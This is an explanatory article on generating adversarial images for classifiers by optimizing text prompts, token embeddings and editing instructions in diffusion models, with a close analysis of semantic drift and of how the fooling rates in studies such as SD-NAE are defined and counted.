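# Adversarial images made by optimizing text prompts, embeddings and editing instructions

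## How text steers an image generator and where an attack can act

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "broccoli", with a confidence score. A text-to-image model takes a written description, called the prompt, and returns a picture. Since 2023, several research groups have combined the two. They generate a picture, pass it to a classifier (the target classifier), and adjust the text side of the generator, without editing the pixels directly, until it produces a picture that looks ordinary to people but gets the wrong label.

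Image generators appeal to people who test classifiers because they can produce realistic images. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard test collections lean towards simple compositions, so a good score on them can overstate how well a classifier works. A generator can supply the odd colours, angles and backgrounds that those collections lack. However, there is no real cat behind a generated picture of a cat to confirm its label. The class named in the prompt is the intended label, and the class that people assign to the finished picture is its human label. The two can differ because the search changes the text that was meant to produce a cat. This is called semantic drift, and where it happens the classifier may well be right. The share of published failures that are due to drift rather than classifier error depends a good deal on which part of the generator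 the search changes.

### From a prompt to a picture

Lin and colleagues explain their attack with the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", which can also illustrate how a generator turns words into pixels. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into words and pieces of words and replaces each with a token, which is an index number in a fixed dictionary. A table then maps each token to a list of numbers, or vector, called the token embedding. The surrounding words don't affect this embedding, so "cat" gets the same one in prompts about a cat on a sofa and a cat in a spacesuit. Filler tokens bring the sequence up to a set length K.

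The text encoder, a neural network, reads these K vectors together and works the context in. Its output is the text embedding:

e_text = E(e_0, e_1, …, e_(K−1))

The image generator receives the text embedding e_text, not the words themselves. If a search changes the token embedding of "cat", the encoder still combines it with the unchanged embeddings of "high-quality" and "image". A search can also change e_text directly, after the encoder has run, and so alter the representation of the whole description in any direction.

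On the image side, Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind much of this research, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It works on a compressed array, called the latent, instead of on pixels. An encoder turns a picture into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent into a picture. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), an attack that edits photographs, uses colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and latents of 32 by 32 by 4, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

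To train the generator, its developers add random noise of varying strength to the latents of captioned pictures. A network ε learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the text embedding, and training minimizes the average of

‖noise − ε(z_t, t, e_text)‖²

To generate an image, the program starts with an array of random numbers, called the initial noise. At each step, the trained network predicts the noise in the array and the program removes a portion of it. Lin and colleagues use 20 steps. The decoder then turns the clean latent into a picture in a single pass.

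Text enters at every one of those steps, through a mechanism that the field knows as cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished latent produces a query vector, and each position in the text embedding produces a key and a value. The network compares queries with keys and gives every location a weighted mixture of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here K is the matrix of keys, not the length of the prompt, and d is the length of a key. If a location's query strongly matches the key at the "cat" position, that location draws most of its text information from there. The network uses the same text embedding at every step, so any change to the embedding affects all twenty steps of generating an image.

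The whole procedure shrinks to one line:

x = G(z; e_text)

where x is the picture, z the initial noise, and G stands for all the denoising steps and the decoder. Lin and colleagues keep z fixed while they search, so that whatever changes in x comes from the text.

Small changes to the text often make large changes to the picture. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, note that "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may give wildly different cats. Even a single token embedding can specify a particular object. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, took three to five photographs of an object, such as a teapot or a toy, and optimized one new token embedding for 5,000 steps, leaving the generator's weights unchanged. Prompts such as "A photo of S*", where S* is a made-up word for the new embedding, then reproduced the object. Attacks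 on token embeddings use much the same method, but they optimize the embedding to make a classifier err, and in doing so they can change the embedding for "cat" so much that it no longer means "cat".

### Guidance, for prompts and for edits

The formula G hides one more dial. Image generators follow their prompts more closely when the sampling procedure exaggerates the effect of the text, and the usual way to do so comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the conditioning (the information that steers the model, in this case the text) for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise with the text and without it. At each generation step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

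ε̃(z_t, c) = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

Here c is the conditioning, ∅ the blank, and s the guidance weight. The bracket holds the difference that the text makes. With s = 0 the text has no effect, with s = 1 the sampler uses the plain conditional prediction, and above 1 it moves past that prediction, further from the blank one. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · ε(z_t, c) − w · ε(z_t, ∅), so s = 1 + w. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE and DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted the method. Lin and colleagues leave s at Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5.

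A large guidance weight has two opposing effects on a search. Ho and Salimans show in a toy example with three classes that stronger guidance moves the samples of each class away from the other classes and packs them into smaller regions. A generator with a weight of 7.5 should therefore tend to draw typical cats, which helps keep the intended label correct but makes unusual cats harder to find. The weight also amplifies the effect of any change the search makes to the text. If the search replaces c by c′, the guided prediction at a given z_t shifts by s · [ε(z_t, c′) − ε(z_t, c)], which is 7.5 times the shift in the plain prediction.

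Classifier-free guidance is so named because it does without the image classifier used in an older method. In that method, Dhariwal and Nichol steered diffusion models with the classifier's gradient, the direction of change that most raises its confidence in the wanted class. Ho and Salimans observed that such sampling can be seen as a gradient-based attack on the classifier, and that it might raise classifier-based quality scores for that reason alone. Dai and colleagues, working at the same time as Lin and colleagues, deliberately made this kind of guidance adversarial by changing the sampling procedure while leaving the text unchanged.

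Editing an existing photograph adds a second condition. InstructPix2Pix, the model of Brooks and colleagues, takes a source image and an editing instruction such as "make it in snow". The model's encoder turns the source image into a latent, which joins the noisy latent as extra input channels, while the instruction passes through the text encoder and cross-attention just as a prompt does. Brooks and colleagues trained the model on more than 450,000 synthetic examples, with instructions from the language model GPT-3 and image pairs from Stable Diffusion. They blanked the source image alone in 5% of examples, the instruction alone in another 5%, and both in a further 5%, which gives the network the three predictions that the new formula needs:

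ε̃(z_t, c_I, c_T) = ε(z_t, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε(z_t, c_I, ∅) − ε(z_t, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε(z_t, c_I, c_T) − ε(z_t, c_I, ∅)]

The weight s_I sets how strongly the source image c_I influences each step, and s_T does the same for the instruction c_T. When both weights are 1, the guided prediction reduces to ε(z_t, c_I, c_T). To measure the trade-off between the two, Brooks and colleagues kept s_T at 7.5 and varied s_I from 1.0 to 2.2.

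Raising the image weight, s_I, preserves detail but weakens the edit, while raising the text weight, s_T, risks editing too much, as *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) notes. *SynCDR* (2024) used InstructPix2Pix to turn photographs of birds into paintings, and at an image weight of 1 some results no longer showed the same category of bird. The researchers tried four settings between 1 and 1.6 and chose 1.2. They were making training data, not trying to fool a classifier, so the drift came only from the editing model and its settings.

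### What a search can change

An attack can act at several points along this path. At some of them the variable is continuous and a search can adjust it in very small steps, while at others it is discrete and can only switch between separate values.

| What the search changes | Kind | Can a person read the result? | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token embedding | Continuous | No; the new vector matches no word | The generator's internals, and usually gradients through generator and classifier |
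| The whole text embedding | Continuous | No | The same, but without gradients through the text encoder |
| The words of the prompt | Discrete | Yes, if the search keeps to sensible sentences | Outputs of both models are enough |
| The editing instruction | Discrete | Yes, on the same condition | Outputs of both models are enough |
| The guidance weights | Continuous | Only as numbers, which describe nothing in the picture | Outputs are enough for two single weights; large arrays of weights call for gradients |

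An attacker with white-box access to a model can compute gradients through it, while one with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. These attacks involve two models, a generator and a classifier, and the attacker may have different access to each. Anyone can run a private copy of Stable Diffusion and inspect its internals, so white-box access to the generator is a modest assumption. White-box access to the classifier is a bigger assumption if the classifier belongs to someone else, but a developer testing their own classifier already has it.

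A search with gradients works backwards from the classifier's error through the decoder, each denoising step and, for a token embedding, the text encoder, to find the direction in which to nudge the vector. This takes a lot of memory and computation. Lin and colleagues report about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and a minute of computing for one picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Gradients are not strictly necessary, even for continuous variables. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) describes a search over the latent vectors of an older type of generator without white-box access to the classifier. But a long vector has many directions to try, which adds to the number of queries.

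An altered token embedding that began as "cat" ends at a nearby point that matches no entry in the vocabulary, so a person must look at the images it produces to find out what they have in common. The point also need not behave like a word. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) reports that embeddings optimized only to match an image ended up in sparse regions of the embedding space, unlike those seen in training, and no longer combined properly with the other words in a sentence. The paper addresses this by adding a term to the optimization that keeps the vector close to ordinary embeddings. Lin and colleagues allow for a similar penalty on the distance from the original "cat" embedding. Changing the whole text embedding loosens the tie to a word further, and Lin and colleagues found it less effective than changing the one token. They suspect that much of the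 change falls on positions that have no bearing on the class, including filler.

A prompt is far more useful to a tester. If the classifier fails on "a cat in a wicker basket under a red lamp", the tester can use that description to decide what to photograph next. But words can't be changed in small steps, since there is nothing halfway between "basket" and "lamp". The search therefore has to substitute words, generate images, query the classifier and compare the results, or use gradients only as a hint about which substitution to try. The generated image may also not match the prompt.

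An editing instruction has the same advantages and drawbacks, but the source photograph also comes with a human-assigned label. Liu and colleagues choose the instruction beforehand and use the search to adjust the guidance strength, with a separate factor for each entry of the latent. A reader can tell from "make it in snow" what kind of edit was made, but not how much of the photograph was preserved.

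A pixel attack alters a finished picture, and a tight limit on the size of the change keeps the original label correct. Changing the initial noise keeps the same prompt but makes the generator produce another of the many pictures that fit it.

### Where the idea came from

The pixel attack is the oldest of these. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that a person can hardly perceive. They computed the change by maximizing the network's error. The same change also misled a second network that had learned from different data, an effect now known as transfer. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

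η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the classifier's loss for image x with correct label y, θ is the classifier's weights, and ε is a small cap on the change to any pixel (unrelated to the noise predictor above). One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers are still trying to explain why this happens, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt.

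There is little dispute about the label of an adversarial image made by changing a labelled photograph too slightly for people to see, because the original label still applies. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, instead generated new images, which had no original label to carry over. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier kind of image generator, to draw a picture from a random vector z and a class label y. They then kept y fixed and searched over z for pictures that a classifier got wrong. One term in their loss rewarded misclassification, a second kept z near a random starting point so that the results would vary, and a third penalized pictures that an auxiliary classifier did not recognize as the intended class.

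Because these pictures had no labelled originals, Song and colleagues had five paid online workers label each one and took the majority answer. Workers could also answer that a picture showed no valid class. In one experiment, they made 1,000 pictures of each handwritten digit against each of two classifiers with mathematically certified defences against small perturbations. The classifiers misclassified every picture, by design. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other, but for the digit 1 these figures fell to 48.3% and 57.3%. Handwritten digits are among the least ambiguous images, so pictures meant to show things like cats or broccoli may also often fail to show the intended class.

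In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues searched real photographs for natural adversarial examples, which are realistic, unperturbed pictures that people and the classifier label differently. They downloaded images for 200 classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They discarded a photograph if ResNet-50 classifiers, a standard type, recognized it in any of ten crops or gave its correct class more than 15% confidence. Graduate students then went through the remaining photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 1,452 reached a shortlist that limited repeats of the same misclassification, from which the students picked 80. The final dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, classified around 2% of them correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly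 90%.

Those labels are about as reliable as any in this field because they rest on real objects and human inspection. But filtering cannot produce a particular failure on demand. A tester who wants dragonflies in fog has to hope that somebody photographed one and that the classifier misses it. Lin and colleagues give this as their reason for generating pictures instead. By 2023, Stable Diffusion and InstructPix2Pix were available to do this with complex scenes, which Song and colleagues had not attempted in their work with digits and faces.

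Song and colleagues had fixed the class and searched the noise. With the move to text, Lin and colleagues instead fix the noise and search the embedding of the class word, so their search alters the input that was supposed to make the picture a cat.

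## When a wrong prediction counts against the classifier

Lin and colleagues define the natural adversarial examples for a classifier as the set

A = {x ∈ S : O(x) ≠ F(x)}

where O(x) is the human label of picture x, F(x) is the classifier's prediction, and S contains the images that arise naturally in the real world and look realistic to people. The prompt doesn't appear in this definition. A search program knows the prompt, though, while O(x) is unknown until somebody looks at the picture. So the cheap thing to count is how often the prediction differs from the class named in the prompt. Song and colleagues spelled out the condition under which this works: with an ideal generator, which always draws the class it receives, every such mismatch is an error by the classifier.

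The definition in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) also covers unrealistic images. It includes any picture with a recognizable class, so a crude cartoon cat would qualify if the classifier labeled it a teapot. Strictly speaking, no generated picture arises naturally, and Lin and colleagues use Stable Diffusion only to approximate S.

### What to compare the prediction with

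*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the competing definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare the classifier's prediction with. An attacker changes an input x into x′, and c gives the true label of any input.

| Name | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | F(x′) ≠ F(x) |
| Corrupted instance | F(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | F(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

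The three conditions agree if the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. Pixel attacks usually meet both requirements, but an attack through text may fail the second because it can change what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues count their editing attack as successful when the prediction differs from the source photograph's label, which is the corrupted-instance condition. The definition that uses O and F is the error-region condition.

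Diochnos and colleagues show how much the choice of definition matters by considering a perfect classifier. It makes no errors, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. But if an edit turns a cat into a fox, the classifier correctly changes its answer from "cat" to "fox", and the other two definitions count this as a successful attack.

The corrupted-instance condition can also make a classifier look too good. Diochnos and colleagues study simple rules over on-off switches, and a small example of this kind shows how. Suppose the true answer is "yes" when switches 1 and 2 are on, but the classifier has wrongly learned to require all of switches 1 to 10. With all ten off, both answers are "no". Turning on switches 1 and 2 changes the true answer to "yes", so the classifier's "no" is now wrong. The corrupted-instance condition doesn't count this as an error, because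 the prediction still matches the original answer and will do so until all ten switches are on.

The reason for using a worse definition is practical. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region version typically can't be measured, because new inputs come without labels, and adopts the corrupted-instance version instead. Generated pictures can be labeled, but people have to look at them to do it.

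### Sorting the outcomes

For a picture x, let y be the intended label, h = O(x) the human label and f = F(x) the classifier's prediction. The raw rate counts every picture with f ≠ y. A strict definition counts only pictures that still show the intended class but that the classifier gets wrong (h = y, f ≠ y). A loose definition counts any picture with a clear human label that differs from the prediction (f ≠ h).

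| Case | Labels | Raw | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction, no drift | h = y, f = y | No | No | No |
| Classifier error | h = y, f ≠ y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift with a correct classifier | h ≠ y, f = h | Yes | No | No |
| Drift and error together | h, f and y all differ | Yes | No | Yes |
| No clear human label | h undefined, f ≠ y | Yes | No | No |
| Unnoticed drift | h ≠ y, f = y | No | No | Yes |

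In the last case the prompt asked for a cat, the picture shows a fox, and the classifier answers "cat". It is wrong about the picture, but its answer matches the prompt, so the raw count treats it as correct. The raw rate is the sum of the other cases with f ≠ y:

P(f ≠ y) = P(h = y, f ≠ y) + P(h = f ≠ y) + P(h, f, y all differ) + P(h unclear, f ≠ y)

In a hypothetical search of 200 attempts, each ending in one picture, the classifier's prediction differs from the intended label in 100. People check those 100 and find 60 that still match the intended label and that the classifier got wrong, 25 that drifted and that it labelled correctly, 10 that drifted and that it also got wrong, and 5 that nobody can label with confidence. The raw rate is 100/200, or 50%. The strict rate is 60/200, or 30%, and the loose rate is (60 + 10)/200, or 35%.

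If a larger panel settled all five unclear pictures in favour of the intended label, the strict rate would rise to 32.5% and the loose rate to 37.5%. If eight of the 100 uninspected attempts contained unnoticed drift, the loose rate would rise from 35% to 39%. The raw rate can also rank attacks in the wrong order. A rival attack with 80 counted successes, 72 of them classifier errors, has a raw rate of only 40% but a strict rate of 36%, higher than the first attack's 30%.

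Lin and colleagues use the strict rule in their experiment and describe the resulting fooling rate as a lower bound. They argue that a picture made from a broccoli prompt that no longer shows broccoli is still a natural adversarial example if the classifier mislabels whatever it does show. That is right by their definition, but a tester can no longer use the picture to learn how the classifier handles broccoli. The rate also depends on whether attempts or pictures are counted. Each of their attempts produces a series of pictures and succeeds if any one of them qualifies, so a rate per attempt can be far higher than a rate per picture.

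All of this assumes that h is a single label. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, instead start from the distribution of labels that annotators give a picture and take the most frequent one. Their definition covers only altered images whose original has exactly one correct label and is classified correctly. Without these conditions, an attacker could claim success by leaving an already misclassified image alone, or by pushing the classifier from one valid label to another. The altered image must keep the same most frequent label, the classifier must predict a different one, and people must not rate the altered images as noticeably more modified than the originals.

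However, the requirement of one correct label applies to the original image, and the altered image can be much less clear. Suppose 95 of 100 people call the original a cat, but only 40 call the altered version a cat, while 35 call it a fox and 25 a dog. "Cat" is still the most frequent answer, so the conditions on labels count a prediction of "fox" as a successful attack. That seems too strict. A tester can avoid it by assigning a human label only when, say, 80% of people agree, and reporting the other pictures as unclear.

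How often pictures are unclear also depends on how narrow the classes are. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for great white sharks and tiger sharks. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider it unreasonable to credit an attack for making a classifier confuse the two. They merged fine classes into broader ones and counted an attack as successful only if the prediction fell outside the broad class. Their measure also requires the classifier to be right about a companion picture made without the attack. SD-NAE's success rate, averaged over six classifiers, fell from 47.4% under the ordinary labels to 31.8% under the broader ones. The broader test also used different prompts, which named both the broad class and the fine one, so the labels may not explain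 the whole drop. Still, a good part of the original success seems to have come from confusions between similar classes.

### From misclassified pictures to generalization errors

A classifier generalizes if it performs well on new images from the source that supplied its training data. The case for generated adversarial images is that they reveal failures of this kind, and it has a few steps:

1. The generator produces natural images.
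2. The picture still shows the intended class.
3. The classifier gives it a different label.
4. Therefore, the classifier fails on natural images of that class.

The best support for this argument predates text-to-image diffusion. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, think of natural images as lying on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Moving along the surface changes things like the slant of a letter, while stepping off it adds patterns that no real image contains. They found that ordinary pixel attacks step off, almost at a right angle. They call a misclassified image x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example if the true distribution still favours the original label:

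F(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

To find such images, they encoded a test image as a latent vector z and searched for a small change ζ that maximizes the classifier's loss L on the decoded result:

max over ζ of L(F(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3 in size

Stutz and colleagues built one of their datasets from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random, so they know its manifold exactly. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are "merely generalization errors".

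This is good evidence that the argument can work, but it depends on conditions that a text-to-image attack doesn't reproduce. One premise is that the picture still shows the intended class. Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each class, so the one for the digit 5 had learned only from fives. In the typeface data, the letter is fixed while the search varies the transformation. Stable Diffusion has no such safeguard, because one network draws every class and Lin and colleagues' search adjusts the class word's embedding, which ought to fix the label.

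The assumption that the generator produces natural images was already doubtful for simpler pictures. On a dataset of clothing images, Stutz and colleagues found a weaker relation between on-manifold attacks and test error, which they attributed to generated examples that weren't close enough to real generalization errors. On photographs of faces, most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic, although the attack still succeeded less often against classifiers that generalized better. Stable Diffusion is a much better generator, but Lin and colleagues still judged that 8 of 100 broccoli pictures looked unnatural before any search, and 24 of 400 during it. The generator also wasn't trained on altered embeddings, so good results with ordinary words don't guarantee good results with them.

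Confirming that the classifier's label changed is easier than establishing why. Lin and colleagues began with 100 random ImageNet classes and had the classifier label unaltered Stable Diffusion pictures of each. They dropped the 75 classes in which its accuracy was below 90%. The generator may have drawn the wrong thing, or the classifier may cope badly with generated pictures, which here were also small and had been enlarged to the classifier's usual size. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by starting each search from a picture that the classifier labeled correctly. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the new mistake to the search, but the search may still have relied on some quirk of generated images, such as a faint texture, that photographs lack.

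Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it seems, because a picture can look realistic and still be very unlikely to occur. A sharp photograph of a gorilla in a hotel lift would look real, but a classifier for wildlife cameras may never be given one. Conversely, Fazlija and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains old photographs with low resolution and uneven lighting that modern viewers may find odd, so a picture with the same flaws can fit that collection better than a polished one. They therefore judge altered images against the source collection rather than an ideal of photographic realism.

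The ordinary error rate weights each mistake by how often its picture occurs:

error rate = Σ p(x) · [F(x) ≠ O(x)]

The bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A successful search shows that the bracket is 1 for some picture, but gives no information about p(x). Stutz and colleagues make the same point about training on such examples, noting that with a perfect decoder the search finds hard images regardless of their likelihood. Suppose one classifier mislabels a tenth of ordinary cat pictures and another mislabels one in a thousand. On 20 random cat pictures, the worse classifier makes at least one mistake about 88% of the time and the better one about 2% of the time. A gradient search that steers towards mistakes might succeed against both nearly every time. Its success rate measures how easily the search can reach a mistake, which may not match how often ordinary use produces one.

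How likely a picture is to turn up by chance matters much less for security, since an attacker can choose the picture. Song and colleagues give the example of a newly manufactured stop sign with a different font or size, which people still recognize and a classifier may not. The attacker would have to make or submit such an object. It is just as important here that the picture keep its label, because a sign that no longer looks like a stop sign to drivers misleads them as well as the classifier.

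### Why the search favours ambiguous pictures

A search against a classifier selects for drift, which makes drift a bigger worry than if it were just random noise in the generator. A targeted attack, for example, rewards pictures that the classifier labels as a chosen wrong class. If the prompt asks for a cat and the target is "fox", a good picture of a fox gets a near-perfect score, and the classifier term doesn't distinguish it from a misclassified cat. An untargeted attack, which only lowers the score for "cat", does equally well with a picture of anything else.

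A simple model, which is only a sketch, explains why borderline pictures should be so common. Let m_O(x) measure how clearly people see a cat in the picture rather than the nearest rival class, with zero where they are evenly split. Let m_F(x) be the same margin for the classifier, and e(x) the difference between them:

m_F(x) = m_O(x) + e(x)

The search has to bring m_F below zero, either by making the picture look less like a cat, which lowers m_O, or by finding a picture where the classifier's margin is far below people's, which makes e large and negative. Suppose the search starts at m_O = 4 with e = 0. If the cat stays as clear as it was, e has to fall below −4. If the picture becomes ambiguous enough to bring m_O down to 1, e only has to fall just below −1. Any working classifier has learned many of the features that distinguish cats from foxes, so its gradient points partly towards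 removing those features, and changing the embedding of "cat" is a convenient way to remove them.

When the prediction flips, m_F is zero, so m_O = −e. If the classifier is close to human judgement, e is small and the picture must lie near the boundary where people are undecided. Drift should therefore account for a larger share of the successes counted against better classifiers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drift accounts for 40 counted successes against each of two classifiers, and that the search also finds 60 real errors by the weaker one but only 10 by the stronger. Drift then makes up 40% of the successes against the weaker classifier and 80% of those against the stronger.

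Research on human perception gives the classifier some support. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images along the decision boundaries of neural networks, and people disagreed about what these images showed. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the idea to facial expressions and uses a diffusion model to keep the images natural. This work is not an exact match for adversarial attacks, because it sought images that left the classifier uncertain, whereas an attack may continue until the classifier is confidently wrong. But an image can be ambiguous even when the classifier is confident. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made confident predictions about images that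 people found ambiguous or misleading.

Hu and colleagues note that when gradients run back through every denoising step, it is hard to tell whether the result is an adversarial example for the classifier or for the image generator. The generator is also a neural network, so a small change to its input may make it produce something other than what the text describes. They blame this for SD-NAE images that did not match their prompts.

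One remedy is the optional distance penalty on the embedding, but Lin and colleagues found they could often set its weight to zero when the search was short, since a few steps can't move the embedding far. To check that small changes preserve the label, they moved a class word's embedding by increasing amounts in a random direction, and the subject of the picture stayed the same after small moves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search moves in the direction that most hurts the classifier's score for the class. If the model above is right, that direction is more likely than a random one to remove the class from the picture. Pixel attacks exploit the same difference, since a classifier may tolerate random noise but fail on a computed change of the same size.

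Another remedy is to check for the intended class with an auxiliary classifier. Song and colleagues used one and hypothesized that its predictions would be relatively uncorrelated with those of the target classifier. But if the two misclassify some of the same pictures, the auxiliary classifier will reject some that a tester is looking for, such as a picture that people plainly see as a cat but both classifiers label as something else.

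## Experiments that optimize token embeddings by gradient

SD-NAE limits drift by changing the embedding of a single word and taking only a few small steps. Lin and colleagues presented it in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Their one main experiment had 200 runs. A later attack copied much of SD-NAE's design, including how it selects classes and starting pictures.

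### One run, step by step

A run starts from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and an array of initial noise z, which stays the same throughout. The program then repeats a loop:

1. The text encoder reads the prompt's token embeddings and produces the text embedding.
2. Stable Diffusion turns z and the text embedding into a picture.
3. The target classifier gives a probability for each of its classes, and the program computes a loss from them.
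4. The program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the "cat" embedding.
5. An optimizer moves that embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The other words keep their embeddings, and the weights of the text encoder, the generator and the classifier stay frozen. To get from the loss back to the word, the program applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂ê_k = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂e_text · ∂e_text/∂ê_k

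Here ê_k is the altered embedding at position k, where "cat" appears. The three factors correspond, in order, to the classifier, the decoder with all 20 denoising steps, and the text encoder.

Lin and colleagues write the whole search as one minimization:

minimize over ê_k: L(F(G(z; e_text)), y) + λ · R(ê_k, e_k)

with e_text = E(e_0, …, ê_k, …, e_(K−1))

In this formula, F returns probabilities, not a single label. R is the distance, for example Euclidean, between the altered embedding and the original, and λ sets its weight. For a targeted attack towards "fox", y is "fox" and the loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p(fox). For an untargeted attack, y is "cat" and the sign flips, L = log p(cat), so that minimizing L lowers the probability of "cat".

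The targeted loss reaches its minimum of zero when the classifier is certain of "fox". The untargeted loss has no minimum, because log p(cat) falls without bound as p(cat) approaches zero. The optimizer therefore keeps pushing the picture away from "cat" after the classifier has changed its answer, and only the penalty or the end of the run limits how far it goes.

In a short run λ can often be zero, because Lin and colleagues' optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient so that each number typically moves by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.001, at every step. Twenty steps can then shift it by about 0.02. But even small shifts can change what the image shows. Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, ran SD-NAE at the same learning rate for 25 steps and got a human from a prompt for a hamster,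 a tiger from one for a monarch butterfly and a forest from one for a fountain.

### Which variable to search

The target classifier in the original experiment is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The generator is a small version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that produces pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, which the program enlarges to 224 by 224 for the classifier. Lin and colleagues hand-picked ten classes with clear meanings from the 25 on which the classifier scored at least 90%. The ten were broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, strawberry, hamster, jellyfish, lion and microphone. For each class they prepared 20 initial noise arrays that produced pictures the classifier labeled correctly, giving 200 runs of 20 optimization steps each. A run succeeds if, at any step, the classifier mislabels a picture that still shows the intended class.

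They also searched the whole text embedding and the initial noise, and applied Song and colleagues' older method to BigGAN, a strong GAN trained on ImageNet.

| What the search changed | Generator | Fooling rate | Successes in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the class word | Stable Diffusion | 43.5% | 87 |
| Whole text embedding | Stable Diffusion | 20% | 40 |
| Initial noise | Stable Diffusion | 10% | 20 |
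| Random input vector | BigGAN | 14.0% | 28 |

With 200 runs, chance alone could move the top figure by about seven percentage points either way, so the class word's lead is too large to be luck. Its cause is less certain. Lin and colleagues suspect that the initial noise gave a weaker result because the gradient weakens as it passes back through the many denoising steps. A simpler possibility is that the search hardly changed the noise. If the common setup they mention for all three Stable Diffusion searches includes the learning rate, 20 steps could shift each entry of the noise by about 0.02, while the entries have a standard deviation of 1. A fair comparison would try several step sizes for each variable and report the best, as Lin and colleagues did for BigGAN.

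The failed BigGAN runs either barely changed the picture, and the classifier still labeled it correctly, or turned it into nonsense. Lin and colleagues admit that even some of the 28 successes don't look very natural, so the 14.0% success rate is generous. BigGAN and Stable Diffusion also differ in much more than the variable being searched, so comparing their results gives little evidence about whether searching over text works better than searching over noise.

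Searching over the class word might also do better because it can make the hamster look less like a hamster, while searching over the noise mostly produces a different hamster. The label check should remove images that no longer show the class, but borderline ones remain, and for those the result depends on who checks them.

### What the 43.5% counts

Lin and colleagues did the checking themselves. They knew which class each prompt named, and they were looking for successes. Someone checking whether a picture still shows broccoli will probably accept more doubtful pictures than someone who has never seen the prompt and is asked what the picture shows.

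Because a run counts as a success if any step succeeds, such leniency inflates the success rate more than it would if each run were judged on a single picture. Suppose a run produces eight misclassified pictures that have all drifted, and the labeler wrongly accepts each with a probability of 5%. If those mistakes were independent, the run would count as a success 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). Neighbouring pictures in a run look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%. The rule does suit a tester who needs only one good failure and can ignore the other 19 pictures. On average, the first adversarial picture appeared after 9.66 steps.

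The only numbers on picture quality are the broccoli counts, 8 unnatural pictures in 100 before any search and 24 in 400 (6%) during it. The lower rate during the search doesn't show that the search preserves quality, because the 400 pictures include the early steps, when the embedding had barely moved, and every run began with a picture that the classifier had recognized. The relevant rate is the share of unnatural pictures among the misclassified ones. If the classifier had got 100 of the 400 wrong, and all 24 unnatural pictures were among them, that share would be 24%. The counts also don't measure drift away from broccoli, since a misshapen piece of broccoli is still broccoli and a natural-looking picture could show a cauliflower.

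The limited claim that 43.5% is a lower bound is correct, because any picture that passes the strict rule also passes the loose one.

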